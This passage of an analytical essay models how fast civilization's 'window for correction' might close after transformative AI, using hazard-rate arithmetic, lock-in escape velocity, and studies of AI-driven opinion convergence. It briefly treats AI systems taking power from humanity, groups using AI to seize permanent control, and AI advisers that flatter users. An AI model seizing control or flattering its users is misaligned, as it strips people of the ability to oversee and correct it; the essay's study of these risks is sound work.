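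In the example, the effective closing rate starts at 3.5 percent a year and falls to 2.4 percent after 10 years, 0.28 percent after 50 and 0.08 percent after 100. The two possible rates stay fixed, and only the credence in each changes. If the window is still open after 50 years, the probability of the fast rate has dropped from 50 percent to 3 percent. Ord describes this as a change in the observer and not in the thing observed. Weitzman's equations show that the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the current variance of the possible rates, so it falls fastest when uncertainty about the rate is greatest.

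The example with two possible rates is crude, but a smooth distribution over rates has a similar effect. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou, who studied how an animal or a lender should value a reward that may disappear at an unknown rate. The average of the exponential curves, weighted by probability, is the hyperbola 1 ÷ (1 + kt) exactly when the probability of each rate declines exponentially as the rate increases, with an average rate of k. With this distribution and an average closing rate of 1 percent a year, S(t) would be 50 percent after a century and 9 percent after a millennium. A known rate of 1 percent would give 37 percent and 0.005 percent.

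Over long periods, the chance that the window is still open depends much more on how likely it is to close very slowly than on a typical closing rate. Ord points out that if the rate is certain to exceed some positive minimum, the curve eventually becomes exponential again. With equal credence in half-lives of 10 and 1,000 years, the chance of an open window is 25 percent after 1,000 years but only 0.05 percent after 10,000. If the longer half-life had a credence of 10 percent instead of 50 percent, S(100) would fall from 47 percent to 9 percent.

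A curve that flattens because we are unsure how great the danger is can look exactly like one that flattens because the danger passes. Zhao (2026) analyzes this confusion in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Researchers had plotted how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths, and some concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao proves that a common family of such curves can arise when the failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. The same curves could arise even if the failure rate rose during every task. Running the same task repeatedly helps to tell these cases apart, provided that the runs are independent and the model's other assumptions hold. Civilization can't be rerun, so finding out whether the danger is passing requires studying the mechanisms that could make civilization impossible to correct.

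The difference matters for policy. Suppose a treaty could prevent any closing for the first 20 years. In the example with two unknown rates, the treaty would barely raise the chance of an open window at year 1,000, which would stay at about 25 percent, because the same danger would start when the treaty ended. Now suppose that the closing rate really does fall with the calendar and traces exactly the same S(t). The treaty would then cover the most dangerous years and raise the chance to 40 percent. (Both figures are calculated for illustration.)

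### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, set out in Forethought's essay, explains why a regime might become harder to remove the longer it lasts. The leaders of a world government could use 10 secure years to secure 20 more, and then 40, without needing a plan or a technology for ruling forever at the start.

MacAskill does not assign probabilities to these periods. As an illustration, suppose the regime has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period, and that this chance halves with each period after that.

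| Years | Chance of losing power | Still in power at the end | Chance from then on of never losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 to 30 | 5% | 86% | 95% |
| 30 to 70 | 2.5% | 83% | 98% |
| 70 to 150 | 1.25% | 82% | 99% |

The regime's chance of lasting forever is the infinite product 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, which is about 81 percent. It can't fall below 80 percent, because the chances of losing power in each period add up to only 20 percent. If the chance of losing power stayed at 10 percent in every period, the product would shrink to zero and the regime would eventually fall, though that might take a long time. With periods that keep doubling in length, the regime would still have a 48 percent chance of being in power after 1,270 years.

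A regime may last forever even if it starts out weak. If its chance of losing power is 50 percent in the first period and halves each period after that, it has a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. How quickly the chance of losing power falls matters more than where it starts. If that chance starts at 10 percent but falls by only a tenth each period, the regime has a 36 percent chance of lasting forever.

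The window for correction can therefore close before permanent control is technically possible. At year 0 in the table, the leaders can secure their rule for only ten years, yet the regime already has a four-in-five chance of never losing power. Lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, may already have happened, since far fewer outcomes remain likely.

MacAskill suggests the example of the founders of the United States, who put liberal values into a constitution long before advanced AI. Those values have lasted more than 250 years in a recognizable form. If the United States led in superintelligence and built those values into institutions that AI enforces, the founders would have shaped the very long-run future without any technology for doing so. But that outcome would depend heavily on chance, because the founders could not have arranged for AI to enforce their values.

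The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the danger to a regime shrinks over time. A regime can use 20 secure years to prepare for the next 40, but it may still fail, and its opponents can use the same years to organize. The assumption is more plausible for a world government than for a single country, because a world government has no foreign rivals to overthrow it. Its leaders might still choose to give up power, and MacAskill accepts that even a global dictator could. If the chance of that stayed at 1 percent in every period, the regime would eventually end, however well it controlled its enemies. Rule can be permanent only if the leaders' willingness to give up power and other people's ability to remove them both keep shrinking.

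A period when correction is still possible might prolong itself in the same way. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, also by MacAskill, describes a scenario in which the country leading in AI pauses frontier development for one month. After that month, its leaders may see that they need another, and then several more. A global constitutional convention could also adopt a constitution for one year while it continued to deliberate. Each extension would be easier to agree on than a pause of decades, and people would decide on it with better information and more capable AI advisers.

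If the chance of the window for correction closing started at 10 percent and halved with each extension, the same arithmetic as in the table would give the window an 81 percent chance of staying open forever. The early years would also be unusually important, since a little entrenchment or a little reflection can make more of the same likely. A leading country could pause alone in this way only while its lead lasted.

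### Years or steps in capability

All the curves so far measure time in years. But if the danger comes from new AI capabilities, a decade of rapid progress could reduce the chance of correction more than a century of stagnation would. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a related distinction between state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which accumulate for as long as people remain vulnerable, and step risks, which come from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI.

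Gan, who credits the distinction to Bostrom, turns it into hazard rates. State hazard accrues for every month that a model of a given capability is in the world, and step hazard accrues for every unit of capability that developers add. Before any protection from safety research, the total hazard rate is

h(F) + k(F) × speed

where F is the level of capability, h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and speed is how many units developers add each month. Developing more slowly leaves the world at each level for longer, so it increases the total state hazard. It does not affect the total step hazard, because developers still take every step. A pause in development stops step hazard for a while, but state hazard continues.

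Gan models a catastrophe, the irreversible loss of human control over AI, rather than lock-in. That catastrophe would close the window, but so could people who keep full control of their AI systems and use them to rule permanently. Applying the distinction between state and step hazards to the closing rate therefore extends Gan's model. Some routes to lock-in resemble state hazards. For example, an AI that could help a small group seize power is a danger in every year that such a group might obtain it. Other routes resemble step hazards, such as writing the first constitution that AI will enforce.

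Suppose a transition has ten steps in capability, and the cumulative hazard of the window for correction closing rises by 0.03 with each step and 0.01 with each year. Over a ten-year transition the hazard totals 0.4, so the window has a 67 percent chance of being open at the end. Over a forty-year transition it totals 0.7, and the chance is 50 percent. If only the steps added hazard, the chance would be 74 percent at either speed. The faster transition keeps its advantage only if the yearly hazard ends when the transition does. If it continues, the window has a 50 percent chance of being open at year 40 in both cases.

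Faster development could also make each step more dangerous. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) assume that transition risk grows with the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. Each unit of capability then adds hazard in proportion to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. At ζ = 1, speed has no direct effect on this hazard, as with Gan's step hazard. At ζ = 2, taking the ten steps four times as slowly would cut their total hazard from 0.3 to 0.075. If the steps were the only danger, the chance that civilization is still correctable at the end would rise from 74 to 93 percent.

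Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological development may lower the long-run risk of catastrophe, because it shortens the time spent in dangerous states and because richer societies will pay more for safety. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* adds that halting development is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. The same applies to lock-in, because a world that stopped at a technology level with a constant closing rate would eventually lose its ability to change course. The argument for speed is harder to apply to lock-in, because more advanced technology might make permanent control easier, and the rich and powerful may be reluctant to pay for protection against a lock-in that benefits them.

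The distinction also explains how a burst could arise without any unusual event. Gan's main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measured data, has an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Capability rises slowly and then very fast, and three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The scenario assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, so calm follows the burst. If lock-in depends on capability in a similar way, a half-life in years means little without a forecast of how fast AI will advance.

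### When a closed window can reopen

Regimes fall, and rulers sometimes give up power. Let a closed window reopen at a hazard rate ρ, and let an open one close at the rate λ as before. S(t) still gives the chance that the window has never closed, but the chance of finding it open in a given year is now higher. After a long time, closings and reopenings balance, so λ times the share of time open equals ρ times the share of time closed. The long-run share of time open is therefore

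ρ ÷ (λ + ρ)

If the window for correction closes at a rate of 2 percent a year and reopens at a rate of 0.5 percent, it stays open for an average of 50 years at a time and closed for 200, so in the long run it is open 20 percent of the time. If it is open at the start, the chance that it is open in year t is 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.025t), which is 27 percent after a century.

The same formula describes a window that never closes with probability 20 percent and otherwise closes for good at 2.5 percent a year. The two worlds have the same chance of an open window in every year, but in the second, 80 percent of possible histories end in a fixed future, while in the first, every history brings another chance to correct past mistakes if civilization lasts long enough. We can't distinguish these worlds using only an estimate of whether people will be able to change course in 2200.

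Strict lock-in is the case where ρ = 0. The long-run share of time the window is open is then zero, and the curve for a constant closing rate is again e^(−λt). If the reopening rate is constant and above zero, the window eventually reopens, but at 0.001 percent a year the average wait is 100,000 years.

If the reopening rate keeps falling, a lock-in can last forever even though the rate never reaches zero. The regime that reaches escape velocity could lose power in any period, but it has an 81 percent chance of never losing it. Anyone arguing that a lock-in is temporary must therefore show both that its rulers could fall at any time and that the chance of their fall doesn't shrink too quickly. Even if the lock-in ends, people who regain the power to choose may have less to choose from, because the regime could have used up resources or created a population designed to want something else.

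## The race between learning and closing

In Rozendal's Extinction Button thought experiment, a person has one hour to press a button that would permanently end all sentient life, after which the button disappears. The person will die painlessly even if they don't press it, so self-interest doesn't affect the choice. They give some credence to moral theories that make the future good and some to theories that make it bad. They lean toward good on the weak grounds that happiness and suffering seem to take the same energy to produce and that future agents are more likely to aim for happiness, so they don't press the button. Thirty years later, scientists prove that suffering takes far less energy to produce than happiness, but nobody can revise the decision.

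People in this story learn what they needed to know only after the option has expired. If such a proof were equally likely to arrive at any moment, with an average wait of 30 years, the chance of getting it within the hour would be about 1 in 263,000. Rozendal uses the case to show how easily new evidence could reverse an estimate of the future's value, and adds that real decisions are more complex. A real window should last longer than an hour, but people still have to gain the insight and act on it before the window closes.

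### The chance that learning comes first

Suppose that people gain the insight and act on it at a constant learning rate μ, that the window closes at a constant rate λ, and that neither process affects the other. For learning to win at time t, the window must still be open, which has probability e^(−λt). The insight must also arrive at that moment and not before, which has probability density μe^(−μt). Adding up the product over all times from zero to infinity gives

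P(learning comes first) = ∫ μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt) dt = μ ÷ (μ + λ)

The result has a simple reading. One event or the other happens at a total rate of μ + λ, and the chance that the first event is learning equals learning's share of that total. If the window instead has a fixed deadline T, only the arrival of the insight is random, and

P(learning comes first) = 1 − e^(−μT)

The figures in the table are calculated from an average wait of 50 years for the insight, which makes μ 0.02 a year. The 50-year wait is an assumption chosen for illustration, and the figures are not published estimates.

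| Half-life of the window | Learning comes first | Same, if nobody can act for 20 years | Worth of the option, out of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 22% | 6% | 0.56 |
| 50 years | 59% | 45% | 1.48 |
| 200 years | 85% | 80% | 2.13 |

The answer in the middle row is not 50 percent, even though both processes are listed at 50 years, because the figure for learning is an average wait and the figure for closing is a half-life. An average wait of 50 years corresponds to a half-life of only about 35 years, so learning is the faster process.

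In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's invented example, survival is worth −3.75 units without the option to change course, and the option adds 2.5. The last column multiplies that 2.5 by the chance of learning in time, without the 20-year delay. Even a half-life of 200 years raises the value of survival only to −1.62. This calculation assumes that people do no serious harm while they are still learning, which is reasonable if nearly all the harm lies in the very long run but too generous if people settle much of space in the meantime.

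The third column assumes that the learning rate is zero for 20 years and 2 percent afterward. Institutions might need that long before they can act, or the relevant evidence might not exist until then. Learning can then succeed only if the window is still open after 20 years, so each figure in the second column is multiplied by S(20), which is 25 percent for the shortest half-life and 93 percent for the longest.

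Without a delay, only the ratio of the two rates matters. At a half-life of 10 years, doubling the learning rate and halving the closing rate both raise the chance from 22 to 37 percent. With the delay, halving the closing rate raises it from 6 to 18 percent, while doubling the learning rate raises it only to 9 percent. Slower closing helps more because it also makes the window more likely to stay open during the delay, when nobody is able to act and faster learning can't help.

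For a curve S(t) of any shape, S(t) replaces e^(−λt) in the integral. The four curves compared earlier all gave the window a 50 percent chance of being open at year 50. If the average wait for learning is 50 years, the probability that learning comes first is between 57 and 60 percent for all four. If the average wait is 500 years, the probability ranges from 9 percent, for a deadline at some unknown date in the first century, to 49 percent, for a window that is nearly safe after its first 20 years. People who expect quick learning can therefore ignore most of the argument about the far end of the curve, but that argument may be decisive for people who expect slow learning.

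### Expiry as a discount rate

Economists studying investment reached an equivalent result. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) ask when a government should build a canal through Everglades National Park, given that it can delay construction but can't undo the damage to the park. In one version of their model, a project's value has a constant chance of dropping to zero at any moment, as when a rival's invention makes a new product useless before its launch. Such a drop makes the option to invest worthless, so the investor in effect holds an option with an unknown expiry date. McDonald and Siegel show that raising the chance of a drop has the same effect as raising the interest rate.

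Multiplying the discount factor at a rate of ρ, e^(−ρt), by the option's chance of surviving until year t, e^(−λt), gives e^(−(ρ + λ)t), the discount factor at a rate of ρ + λ. The formula for the race is the case where ρ is zero. A philosopher who gives future people the same weight as present ones must still discount the benefits of later learning, by 6.9 percent a year if the window has a half-life of 10 years. The discount applies only to what correction adds, not to the value of the uncorrected future.

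The rule also holds when the rate isn't constant. *Multiple Stopping and Exercise Boundaries for American Put Options* (2026) credits the mathematician Ester Samuel-Cahn with a general treatment in which, for any random deadline independent of the asset, the probability of surviving to each date can serve as that date's discount factor.

In Traeger's two-period example, waiting is the better choice if the discount factor exceeds two-thirds. If we treat that factor as the chance of learning in time, the example gives a rough standard for how fast learning must be: for waiting to be better, the learning rate must be more than twice the closing rate. Other payoffs would give a different threshold.

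Expiry also shortens the time a decision-maker should wait for better evidence. Under McDonald and Siegel's formula, with an interest rate of 2 percent and moderate volatility, an investor should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. The option to invest in a project that would only break even today is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost, purely because the investor can wait. Adding a 4 percent annual risk of expiry lowers the threshold to 1.5 times the cost and the option's value to 15 cents (both calculated from the formula). By the same logic, people who think the window is closing should act on weaker evidence than they would otherwise require. They would act in time more often but also make more mistaken corrections.

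Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2025), in *Grab It Before It's Gone*, study a problem closer to civilization's, because their decision-maker doesn't know whether the prize is good. An employer watches a job candidate's noisy performance in an interview and can make an offer at any time, but another firm may hire the candidate first. They assume that strong candidates leave the market at least as quickly as weak ones. If strong candidates leave faster, the employer must discount the two types separately.

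Closing rates could vary in a similar way, with the window shutting fastest in the futures that most need correction. Suppose half of all futures have an avoidable loss of 100 and a window with a half-life of 10 years, while the other half have a loss of 10 and a half-life of 50 years. If learning takes 50 years on average, the option is worth 14.1. Multiplying the average chance of learning in time by the average loss gives 22.4, nearly 60 percent too high. The same error inflated the option's value when openness varied between futures, and it can arise from differences in closing rates even if every future starts out fully open.

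### What AI does to the two rates

Transformative AI would change both rates. If it makes learning and closing k times faster, the race ends sooner but the odds stay the same, because kμ ÷ (kμ + kλ) equals μ ÷ (μ + λ). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper about how to prepare for a century of technological progress in a decade, similarly argues that if every process in history sped up uniformly, the same events would happen faster.

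The paper expects uneven acceleration, because human thought, conversation and learning are hard to speed up and many institutions keep rigid schedules. Faster technology therefore has the same effect as slowing down everything that can't keep pace. It would be as if people had lived through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour limit on the decision would probably have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

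The effect of an uneven speed-up is easier to see if we split learning into two stages, discovering the error and acting on it. If discovery takes 40 years on average, action takes another 10, and the window has a half-life of 50 years, the probability that both stages finish in time is 56 percent. This is the product of two ratios, one for each stage. If AI makes discovery and closing ten times faster but political action still takes 10 years, the probability falls to 27 percent. Even instant discovery would raise it only to 42 percent, because the window now has a half-life of 5 years and political action takes twice that on average. These numbers are illustrative, but in general the slowest necessary stage limits the chance of correcting errors, however good AI becomes at finding them.

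It is less clear which stages are truly slow. AI could draft treaties, find compromises, and explain a problem to millions of people at once, which would shorten some political delays. Laws could bring elections forward and shorten terms of office, if the people in power agreed. Generational change looks harder to speed up. If a correction has to wait until people with different values take over, AI would not shorten the wait, and medicine that extends life could lengthen it.

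### Could people learn fast enough?

Optimists can point first to the growth in cognitive labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the total cognitive labor of AI systems was growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. It predicts the largest gains in fields where reasoning or simulation is enough, such as mathematics, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. Much of what a civilization needs to know about its direction seems to be learnable through reasoning or simulation. The proof in the Extinction Button is theoretical, and so are most arguments in ethics.

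The paper also suggests that AI systems could support or outperform people in philosophy, ethics and large-scale strategy while the transition is still under way. They might earn trust by making forecasts that people can check, and this trust might extend to questions that people can't check. Some evidence suggests that people would listen. In one experiment the paper cites, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. Conspiracy theories are a favorable case, though, because they concern facts and believers seldom stand to lose power by changing their minds.

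Rozendal is much less hopeful. Knowing whether the future will be good would be extremely valuable, but trying to find out is worth much less because the information is so hard to get. Rozendal expects us to reach few confident conclusions about what the future will be like, and doesn't expect moral disagreement to end soon. That disagreement is worst in population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. The field has produced several impossibility theorems, and every known theory has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable.

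Rozendal wrote this about human philosophers in 2019, but AI would not remove the whole difficulty. An impossibility theorem proves that no theory can satisfy a set of principles that each look compelling. More intelligence may clarify the conflict or show that one of the principles rests on a confusion. If it doesn't, people have to decide which principle to give up, and they may keep disagreeing. But correction doesn't always require agreement on a complete theory. People with opposed views about the value of creating happy lives can still agree that intense suffering is bad, and may only need to discover that their civilization is causing it.

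The first insight may also be misleading. Bostrom calls a discovery that radically changes the value of pursuing some broad goal a "crucial consideration". Rozendal points out that there may be several, each reversing the verdict of the last, and that we don't know how many remain. If two remain, a civilization that finds the first and acts irreversibly on it does worse than one that finds neither. The formula μ ÷ (μ + λ) accounts only for whether an insight arrives, so that insight has to be the last reversal, or at least one that allows later ones.

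People may also hear the truth and ignore it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this as perhaps the biggest risk from radical new ideas, and mentions institutional inertia and vested interests as causes. People who know that AI can argue persuasively for anything may become more stubborn and reject good arguments along with bad ones. Politicians could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology. An AI adviser that flatters its users would make the problem worse.

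The order of events matters as well. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize power before anyone had AI wise enough to help prevent it, and more advanced systems would then work for that group. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. In the paper's example, the United States and China each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. In these cases the learning rate is close to zero during the most dangerous years, much as in the table's third column. The paper's remedies include making useful AI advice available sooner, even by a few months, and temporarily banning probes from leaving the Solar System so that people have time to deliberate.

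This disagreement greatly affects the result. If the window has a half-life of 50 years, the chance of learning in time is 94 percent with an average wait of 5 years, but 13 percent with an average wait of 500 years. Neither figure is absurd given the evidence. The optimists' case is stronger for factual discoveries than for moral agreement, and weakest for action, where the obstacles have less to do with knowledge than with who has power and what they want.

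### When learning slows down

If the window stays open, a constant learning rate guarantees that the insight eventually arrives, but a falling rate may not. Suppose the rate starts at 2 percent a year, as before, and then shrinks continuously by 2 percent a year. The cumulative hazard of learning then never exceeds 1, so there is a 37 percent chance that the insight never arrives, even if the window never closes. For windows with half-lives of 10, 50 and 200 years, learning comes first with probabilities of 19, 42 and 56 percent, compared with 22, 59 and 85 percent at a constant rate. The decline hurts long windows most because their advantage is the time they leave for late discoveries, whereas a delay at the start hurts short windows most.

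*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one way AI could cause such a decline. In the paper's model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking new, noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's reported beliefs and broadcasts the result, which people combine with their own measurements. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes the beliefs they reported. So they count their own evidence twice, become more confident, and report these more confident beliefs to the AI, which combines and broadcasts them again.

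Whether this echo dies out depends on the number of people and on trust. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, a the weight that the AI gives to each person's reported belief, and b the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The threshold is

(N − 1) × a × b = 1

The group's beliefs converge on the truth if the left-hand side is at or below the threshold, and settle on a false value with probability 1 if it is above. Each round trip between people and AI multiplies the echo by the left-hand side, while the evidence from people's own measurements grows in proportion to time. At a value of 1.1, 100 round trips increase the echo almost 14,000-fold and the evidence 100-fold. New measurements soon have almost no effect on the group's beliefs, and it becomes certain of a value set by early noise.

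With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues caution that a popular AI system may not be far beyond it, because people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. They also note that factors outside the model, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't depend on human opinion, could pull people back toward the truth.

Qiu and colleagues call this outcome lock-in, but it differs from the closing of the window. The window is still open, since members of the group could change course if they saw their error. They don't see it because evidence no longer changes their beliefs, so the learning rate has fallen to nearly zero.

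To test the idea in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held opinions on one of four contested questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an "authority" that had access to the group's opinions, and the simulated people consulted it repeatedly. On all four questions, opinions became less diverse and ended up near one extreme. The result held across eight runs, but it was partly due to the instructions, which described the authority as an expert and required the simulated people to state an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. No new evidence entered the discussion, so the simulations can't show whether evidence would have broken the consensus.

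Simulated people may also conform more than real ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of participants revised stories. Groups of only AI systems lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on those related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend also turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, which fits the hypothesis because newer versions had learned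 from more recent human data.

When the analysis followed individual heavy users and controlled for other differences, version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Even a real drop would show only that people were raising a narrower range of topics, not that they had become stuck in a false belief.

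The model also suggests that reducing trust would help. At a value of 1.1, a 10 percent cut in either kind of trust brings the group back below the threshold. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests a more selective form of distrust, training AI models to discount reports that only repeat earlier ones. In three-round simulations, where simulated people passed AI reports back without adding evidence, this training reduced drift and related errors by 65 to 77 percent in one family of models and by 79 to 91 percent in another. Real people don't label their opinions by origin, so the method would be harder to apply outside a simulation.

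Updating an AI faster can hinder learning. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each receive one piece of information at the start and then learn only from one another and from an AI trained on their beliefs. If the AI updates slowly, some ways of weighting people's beliefs improve the group's final judgment across a broad range of social networks. If it updates too quickly, essentially none do, because the AI is mostly learning from beliefs it has just shaped. Local systems that specialize in particular topics or communities avoid this problem and improve learning even when they update fast. So a single, rapidly retrained AI that everyone consults could both close the window sooner and slow learning.

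People might also stop producing the knowledge that correction needs. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, show that accurate personal advice from AI can lead people to put so little effort into learning that general knowledge eventually disappears. Better ways of pooling what people know make this collapse less likely. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, stress that the collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves, and that the model doesn't estimate how sharply they do. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Programmers may have stopped working through these problems, or they may have started working through them in private chats. They may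 also have moved on to harder problems, which could have raised the learning rate.

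## What has been estimated about when the window closes

If learning takes 50 years on average, it usually comes too late when the window's half-life is 10 years, but in time when it is 200 years. Few published figures help anyone choose between such half-lives. S(t) depends on how long after transformative AI arrives the window closes, whereas writers have estimated when AI will arrive, whether lock-in will happen, and how much of the future lock-in would fix.

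The four quantities are easy to confuse because they can all appear in one scenario. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2035, and in 2060 a treaty permanently gives half of the reachable star systems to governments whose values will never change. Lock-in has then happened, 25 years after AI arrived, and has fixed about half of the future. Someone who correctly predicted the 2035 arrival might still have expected lock-in to take a thousand years or never happen.

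### The one-third estimate

The published figure closest to an estimate of how fast the window closes comes from *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's August 2025 essay for Forethought. Over this century, he writes, "expected variance in the value of the future will reduce by about a third". Most of that reduction would come from causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humanity.

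Variance measures how widely the possible values of the future spread around their average. If the future will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal odds, its variance is 2,500. Once people can be certain which, the variance is zero. MacAskill's figure is an expected reduction because nobody knows which events will happen, so either nearly everything or hardly anything may be settled by 2100.

In this example, variance could fall by a third in very different ways. There might be a one-in-three chance that the outcome is certain by 2100 and a two-in-three chance that the odds are still even. Or the odds might be sure to shift to about 79 to 21 by then, in one direction or the other. The first case looks like a window with a one-in-three chance of closing. In the second, the odds have shifted, but people may have kept all their power to change the outcome.

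MacAskill argues for the figure rather than calculating it. He thinks AGI will probably arrive this century and make permanent institutions possible. He also expects it to concentrate power, because even a small lead could soon become decisive once AI capabilities grow explosively. Leaders would then have good reasons to secure their position, at least for a while. Widespread surveillance, for example, could protect the public from homemade bioweapons and the government from its opponents. Much longer lives would add a selfish motive, since rulers could enjoy their power indefinitely.

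MacAskill also points out how often rulers have tried to make their values permanent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Such cases are good evidence that powerful people will try to entrench their values, but weaker evidence that anyone will succeed, because destroying a rival creed is easier than keeping one's own in power. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). The case that someone will succeed therefore depends mostly on what new technology will allow, and MacAskill says he isn't confident that the relevant events will occur.

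Extinction probably contributes so little to the reduction because MacAskill thinks it would determine less about the future than people assume. Another species on Earth might rebuild civilization, and he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50 percent. Together, these possibilities leave about a one-in-four chance that nobody takes humanity's place. If someone did, the region's value would still depend on who they were and what they did with it.

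### From lost variance to a closing rate

The simplest conversion treats the lost variance as the chance that the window has closed. If the loss spreads evenly over the 75 years to 2100, then e^(−75λ) = 2/3, which gives a closing rate λ of 0.54 percent a year and a half-life of about 128 years. This calculation and the others in the table rest on stated assumptions and are not published results.

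| Assumption | Closing rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| The loss spreads evenly over 75 years | 0.54% a year | 128 years |
| It spreads evenly, but extinction and AI takeover cause half of it and don't count | 0.24% a year | 285 years |
| It spreads evenly, but a closed window settles only half of the variance | 1.46% a year | 47 years |
| The window can close only after AGI arrives, on the dates Metaculus forecasts | 0.79% a year | 88 years |
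| The whole loss falls in five years | 8.1% a year for five years, then zero | Never reached |

The second row uses the smallest share that fits MacAskill's statement that other causes account for most of the reduction. This probably removes too much. Losses from extinction should come out because extinction has its own rate in these models, but an AI takeover that leaves people alive closes the window, so that part of the loss should stay in. MacAskill doesn't give separate figures for extinction and for takeovers that leave people alive.

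The third row allows for a regime that nobody can remove but whose plans nobody can predict. If closing the window settles only half of what was uncertain, a one-third loss requires a two-in-three chance that the window closes by 2100.

The fourth row uses forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, and assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year within each period the forecasts cover. A later start leaves less time for the same loss, so the closing rate has to be higher.

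In the last row, the chance that the window is still open falls to 67 percent and stays there, so the window has no half-life. From the 128-year figure alone, a reader would expect nearly a third of the danger to remain after 2075, although all of it might have passed by 2040.

A deeper difficulty is that variance and correctability can change independently. Suppose that every major power adopts a constitution that protects open debate and lets later generations revise any decision. If people then become confident that civilization will do well, the variance of the future falls even though civilization has become more correctable. If instead a dictator with unstable moods takes permanent control, nobody else can change course, but the future remains about as hard to predict as before.

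Variance can also leave out most of the harm if excellent futures are rare. According to the review *My take on What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote in his 2022 book that the expected value of civilization's survival is less than 1 percent of the best feasible future's value. Suppose the future has a 1 percent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 0, and there is a one-in-three chance that a regime closes the window this century and rules out the good outcome. If the window stays open, the chance of the good outcome rises to 1.5 percent, so the overall chance is still 1 percent. Expected variance falls by only half a percent, because a worthless future was already by far the most likely result.

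So the window could be much more likely to close this century than the one-third figure suggests, if closing it usually confirms a disappointing outcome that people already expected. It could also be less likely to close, if much of the variance disappears simply because people learn where a free civilization is going. MacAskill uses his estimate to judge how much this century matters, and it is informative about that. But it is consistent with a wide range of closing rates, with half-lives from a few decades to a few centuries, and also with a window that becomes safe after one dangerous period.

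### When AI arrives

The Metaculus forecasts that MacAskill cites put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. These imply hazard rates of about 7 percent a year until 2045 and 1.5 percent a year afterward. The rate drops because, if AGI hadn't arrived by 2045, forecasters would conclude that it was harder to build than they had thought, not because they expect AI research to slow down then. Likewise, if the window stays open for decades, a slow closing rate becomes more credible.

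In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a newsletter summary of the essay, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at "over 1 in 3". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself. This estimate is unrelated to the one-third loss of variance. It covers how soon the relevant technology might begin to arrive, not what people would do with it.

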